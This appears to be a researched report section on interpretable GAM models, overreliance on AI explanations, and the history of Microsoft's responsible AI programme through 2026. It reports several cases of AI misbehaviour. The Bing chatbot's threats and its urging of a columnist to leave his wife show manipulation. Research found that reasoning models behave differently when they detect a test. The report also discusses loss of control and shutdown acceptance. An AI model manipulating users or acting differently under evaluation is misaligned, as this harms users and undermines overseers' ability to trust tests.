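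The apartment formula was the simplest kind of GAM, with straight lines instead of curves. Curves can reveal stranger patterns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from data on intensive care patients. One feature measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood, and the predicted risk of death dropped sharply at a value of exactly 332. Staff often hadn't taken this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The model therefore associated 332 with good health, so it would give too low a risk score to a very sick patient whose actual measurement was 332.

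Blood pressure showed a similar problem, with dips in predicted risk near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers think these probably reflect doctors intervening at those levels. If a hospital used the predictions to decide who needed treatment, it could withhold the treatment that had made earlier patients safer.

A user edits a GAM by changing one of its curves, for example by raising the dip at 332 to match the values on either side. Every prediction that uses that part of the curve then changes by a known amount. Microsoft's GAM Changer lets people do this on screen. In its 2023 review, Microsoft describes physicians using the tool to adjust risk models for pneumonia and sepsis to fit their clinical knowledge. Microsoft says this lets them make better treatment decisions, but gives no patient outcomes. An edit can also cause errors. Without the dip, the model would overstate the risk for healthy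 patients whose oxygen nobody measured, so recording missing values as missing would be better.

### Whether glass-box models are as accurate

Outside researchers disagreed about Microsoft's claim in the 2022 review that glass-box models could match black-box accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, stated that GAMs, a type of glass-box model, were known to perform worse than more complex models. *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (2024) stated that GAMs generally don't lose much predictive power.

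Microsoft's claim is plausible for tables in which most columns matter separately or in pairs, but too broad as a statement about machine learning in general. GAMs have done particularly well on large sets of medical records with many continuous variables, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), but they typically handle no more than a few interactions between features. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. A plain GAM adds one amount for each drug, so it cannot represent the danger of the combination. An extension called GA²M, which *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) includes among its interpretable models, adds terms for pairs of features. Those terms could represent the danger of combining the drugs, but not if it arose only in patients who also had weak kidneys, because that interaction involves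 three features.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show which model to believe. Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs in several ways to ten datasets and found that the most accurate ones performed about equally well but showed different patterns in the data. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, one GAM showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one. The first used as few features as possible, so it may have picked up the same information from other features correlated with race. Someone who read its graphs could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

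Models that relied on a few features also tended to serve small groups worse. On census data about income, such a model's prediction loss, a measure of error, was 5 percent higher overall than that of a GAM that used more features. For the 271 people whose race the data listed as "other", it was 19 percent higher. The researchers recommend GAMs built from many small decision trees that take the features in turn. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana of Microsoft, had helped develop that method, but the group results support it independently of the researchers' opinion. The results are also a reason to use the phrase "fully interpretable" carefully, because a GAM's graphs show exactly what the model calculates, but not whether the pattern is true of the world or whether another model would show the opposite.

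None of this carries over directly to large language models. A GAM needs a fixed list of features that each mean something on their own, but the effect of the word "good" in a sentence depends on whether "not" comes before it, on what the sentence is about, and perhaps on something three pages earlier. A language model combines an enormous number of such clues and produces long texts instead of a single score, so it has no short set of curves for a user to read or edit.

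### Overreliance after 2022

A later study of hiring further complicated the case for readable models. According to Microsoft's 2023 review, people made significantly fewer gender-biased decisions when their recommendations came from a black-box neural network than when they came from a simpler word-counting model, which people see as easier to interpret. Microsoft suggests that people rely more on their own judgment when they can't comfortably picture how a system works. That would fit the apartment experiments, but those held the predictions constant. The hiring study compared two kinds of model, so differences in their recommendations may explain part of the result.

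By January 2024, Microsoft stated in its annual review that the mere presence of explanations can increase overreliance. The type of explanation still seemed to matter. In a study where people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies, explanations based on examples fitted their reasoning better than charts of feature importance. In another study, visual explanations helped business experts make recommendations with an AI system, but the experts had high trust in its output whether or not they understood AI.

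Generative AI makes overreliance harder to prevent, because people can mistake a fluent answer for an explanation of why it is right. The 2024 review mentions a lawyer who unknowingly gave a court fictitious citations produced by a chatbot. A confident explanation of why each case was relevant would not have helped, because the lawyer needed to look the cases up. Microsoft's researchers were therefore working on tools that help people check a model's output, including a prototype Excel add-in for inspecting AI-generated code.

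The most encouraging result came from programmers using AI to complete code. When the interface highlighted the code they were most likely to need to change, they finished faster and made better-targeted edits. Like the warning about the apartment's bathrooms, the highlighting directed people to a possible problem instead of justifying the answer. But this approach depends on predicting where the problems are, and programmers may look less carefully at mistakes the interface doesn't highlight.

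## How Microsoft's responsible AI programme fared after 2022

Microsoft's researchers could show that an explanation made people accept wrong answers, but only product teams could act on that finding. A set of rules and committees connects the two groups. Microsoft drafted its AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Aether advises, the Office of Responsible AI writes the Responsible AI Standard, and product teams have to follow it. Microsoft says the office also prepares staff and customers to use AI responsibly, handles sensitive cases and works on public policy.

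A team must send a project to Sensitive Uses review if the system's use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of three things, which Horvitz's page *Aether Committee* sets out:

- causing someone significant physical or psychological injury
- seriously harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as their immigration status or their access to credit, education, housing or healthcare
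- restricting someone's human rights, such as freedom from discrimination or freedom of assembly

The word "misuse" brings more cases under review, because a harmless purpose doesn't exempt a team. Reviewers study the case, compare it with earlier decisions and write guidance for the team. They can also hold a product back.

ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes the early Aether as a non-binding body that promoted fairly vague principles and could not enforce policy. That seems a fair description of its formal powers, but Microsoft did sometimes turn customers away on Aether's advice.

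### Withdrawing face analysis

On 21 June 2022, less than five months after the 2022 review, Microsoft released a new version of the Standard, a 27-page document that Fortune (2022) traced to a review begun two years earlier. The same day, it announced that it would retire features that were supposed to infer a person's emotional state from their face, or attributes such as gender, age, facial hair and makeup. New customers were barred from these features immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Limit Access to its Facial Recognition Technologies*. Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, but only to customers whose applications it had approved. Anyone could still use the software that only detects faces in pictures.

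Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that AI systems need to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve". She also pointed to the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. This is close to the argument about constructs in *Measurement and Fairness*: if nobody can define what a classifier measures, more training data won't make it valid. The similarity doesn't show that Aether's papers caused the withdrawal. According to Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, activists and academics had criticised this kind of software for years, and Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms.

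Researchers who study emotion-reading software warned against reading too much into the announcement. In Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, they noted that Microsoft had referred specifically to "open-ended" access through its programming interface, so narrower uses could continue. Microsoft kept some of the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Still, it removed features that paying customers were using, which is stronger evidence that it enforced its rules than anything in the text of the Standard.

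### The ethics and society team

Many product designers did not know how to apply the principles to their work. The ethics and society team, a product-design group separate from both Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, existed to help them. It invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. The main account of the team's end is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on current and former employees, an internal memo and a recording of a meeting.

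The team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get the latest OpenAI models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team worried about harm Microsoft had already done to society. Montgomery replied that he didn't think he would, since the pressures had not changed. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would move into the product teams.

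On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft stood to make a lot of money by moving fast. When it relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

In 2022, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generated pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E. Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team feared for artists' livelihoods and suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. It also objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users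 full ownership of the images they generated.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting either suggestion. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both statements can be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it did not say what it had changed.

On staffing, Microsoft answered that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI "over the past six years". Microsoft gave no numbers, and a company could have many more such people in 2023 than in 2017 and still have fewer than in 2020.

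The argument for moving the work into product teams is stronger than the statistics Microsoft offered for it. Seven people could not examine every product at a company that size, and specialists who work beside the engineers learn about problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to tell their own manager to wait. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) cites Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, who had visited Microsoft some years earlier. She said the company had spread ethical principles across the organisation by then, and she believed it wanted to do the right thing, but she doubted that the arrangement would last without a central team.

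Microsoft's researchers had described the same conflict less than two months before the team's end. In the January 2023 review, Microsoft reported on interviews and workshops with AI practitioners at three technology companies. The practitioners were under pressure to release products in more countries and to more kinds of people, and struggled to find suitable data or fairness measures when they did not know who would be affected. For example, a hate-speech detector that works in one language or culture may fail in another. Microsoft concluded that "organizational culture and business goals can often be at odds with" what practitioners need. In the same post, it also described the resources needed for responsible use of large models as "fundamentally compatible" with business goals, which may be true over several years but is little help to someone who has to launch a product next month.

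The January 2023 review also cited a survey in which AI practitioners often gave less weight to values associated with responsible AI than the American public did. Some developers may not share the public's priorities, so removing commercial pressure might not be enough.

### The Bing chatbot and Copilot Designer

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it had produced insults and threats. In a long exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it produced declarations of love and text urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The company limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, and later relaxed the limits. A month after the launch, Meyer wrote that many people were still uneasy that Microsoft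 had released the chatbot so early, with inadequate safeguards.

The limits were a sensible fix because they prevented the long conversations in which the trouble appeared. They also suggest that Microsoft had not tested such conversations enough, even though long chats are a foreseeable use of a chatbot.

The next public dispute began with Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer. While testing Copilot Designer, then Microsoft's name for Bing Image Creator, he found that it could produce violent and sexualised images from ordinary prompts. On 6 March 2024, he wrote to the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Jones said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had declined. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for reporting them. After the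 news channel CNBC published his account, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

The 2022 review did not cover what happens when an employee raises a concern and managers disagree. Jones used the internal channels, and the visible changes came after he went outside them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company has since revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Its description of the change does not include how many employees have raised such concerns or what came of them.

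### New rules for agents and frontier models

Microsoft rewrote the Standard in the year to mid-2026, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version separates AI models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply and others that apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps with little supervision. This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the whole Standard. The rules for chatbots that hold open-ended, personal conversations require measures against humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement, with extra protection for young people. They address part of what went wrong with Bing.

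For the first time, the Standard also has a chapter on AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, whether for its employees or for the public. Teams must assess how people might misuse an application, record the remaining risks and explain why they are going ahead. They may not deploy an application for a use on the restricted list.

A separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers advanced models that could threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft first published it in February 2025 and updated it in early 2026. One part of Microsoft's 2026 report presents the update as a way to address loss of control, the risk that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft says the update clarifies how it tracks this risk and "harmful manipulation", but that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational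 policy". Microsoft therefore seems to have told outsiders more about its existing practice without changing much of it.

Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Unlike the Standard, which sets rules for employees, the code describes how Microsoft's own models should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than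 get around the rules.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody can say whether it works. It also covers only the company's own MAI models, although some of Microsoft's applications run on models from other developers.

### What the review counts can show

The 2026 report contains many figures, mostly about how much work the programme did.

| Activity | Microsoft's figure | What the figure leaves open |
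|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses cases, July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450, out of over 1,900 since 2019 | How many projects the reviewers stopped or altered |
| Reviews of generative AI products and features, same period | Nearly 2,500 | How thorough each review was |
| Red-team operations, 2025 | More than 100, 1.5 times the previous year's level | How serious the faults were, and how many Microsoft fixed before release |
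| Reports to the security response centre, 2025 | Over 11,000, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases | How many people the faults harmed |

These figures do show that the programme is large and growing. Nearly a quarter of all Sensitive Uses cases since 2019 came in the latest year. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent involved systems built for particular customers, so reviewers were seeing newer and more specialised work.

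The figures don't show whether the reviews made products safer. In the chapter on releases, Microsoft does not disclose how many products it refused, delayed or changed. A company that reviewed 450 projects, stopped 40 and changed 200 could publish the same number as one that approved all 450 unchanged. Even the number of refusals would need careful interpretation, because a strict programme could refuse very little if teams drop bad ideas before submitting them.

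The amount of work in a "review" also varies. Employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software then assigns requirements that fit its level of risk. This is a reasonable way to handle almost 50 cases a week, but it depends on honest answers and good sorting rules. Microsoft says it has added quality checks but does not give an error rate.

Another weakness of red-team counts is that a model could do well in a red-team exercise but worse with customers. The same Microsoft report describes research that found reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test.

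Individual case studies are more informative. Before launching its MAI-Image-1 picture generator, Microsoft found that requests such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested images of children. It made the filter stricter and accepted that this would also block some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft first released Copilot Health only to selected US adults, because its user research had studied that population.

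These examples show that testing and review can change a product. But Microsoft chose them, and they all end in a successful release. The image-generator study also does not include imitation of living artists among its main risks, which are violence, nudity and child safety. The omission is awkward because the successor model, MAI-Image-2, runs in Bing Image Creator, the tool that worried the ethics and society team in 2022.

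Microsoft does admit to one notable failure after release. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and repaired it. This disclosure is useful because it covers the fault, the investigation and the result. A count of refused or changed releases would give similar detail about what happens before launch.

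Outsiders check some of the work. Microsoft hired ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and worked with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification means that an outside auditor assessed the company's procedures favourably, not that it found each product's answers safe.

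### Aether and the people behind the programme

Aether still advises Microsoft, though its influence is hard to judge. According to *Aether Committee*, it now runs "Laser studies", in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one technology. Such groups studied early versions of GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 and advised the product teams months before release. An earlier Aether project on proving where images and videos come from led to the founding of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for labelling digital content. These links between Aether and products are more direct than any in the 2022 review, but the account comes from the page of Aether's own chairman.

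ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026) recorded that Microsoft's website still named the Aether committee alongside the Office of Responsible AI in May 2026. But Microsoft does not mention the committee in the 2026 report's description of who runs the programme. The senior body in that description is the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. Scott was one of the two executives Montgomery named as the source of the pressure to ship OpenAI's models. His position gives the council the authority to stop a release, but it also makes him responsible for both speed and caution.

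Microsoft eliminated 4,800 jobs in July 2026, about 2.1 percent of its workforce, though Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*, reported that most were in Xbox and gaming. In October, it offered buyouts to nearly 30 percent of its employees, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*. Crampton was still chief responsible AI officer when she signed the foreword to the 2026 report. The report's description of the company's responsible AI community gives no headcount, so it does not show whether the community is growing or shrinking.

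### Whether ethics research is for show

Critics of the technology industry argue that companies pay for ethics research because it improves their reputation and helps them avoid laws, a practice often called ethics washing. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made this argument about the industry in The Intercept in 2019. Microsoft's record gives it some support, since the company published a review about practitioners under commercial pressure and then eliminated a team whose job was to help them. Even that team's memo about Bing Image Creator warned of "brand damage" and bad publicity for Microsoft, perhaps because the team expected executives to listen to that argument.

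The best reply is that a company interested only in its image would have chosen different research. Microsoft's scientists published evidence that interpretable models could make people worse at spotting mistakes, that explanations could increase overreliance, and that popular tests for stereotyping had many faults. Outsiders can use those results whatever Microsoft's motives were. The company also withdrew face-analysis features it could have kept selling.

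This defends the research well, but the programme less well. A paper can be honest and useful even if the company that paid for it ignores the findings when a competitor is about to launch. Microsoft could answer that part of the criticism by publishing how often its reviewers said no and how often executives overruled them.
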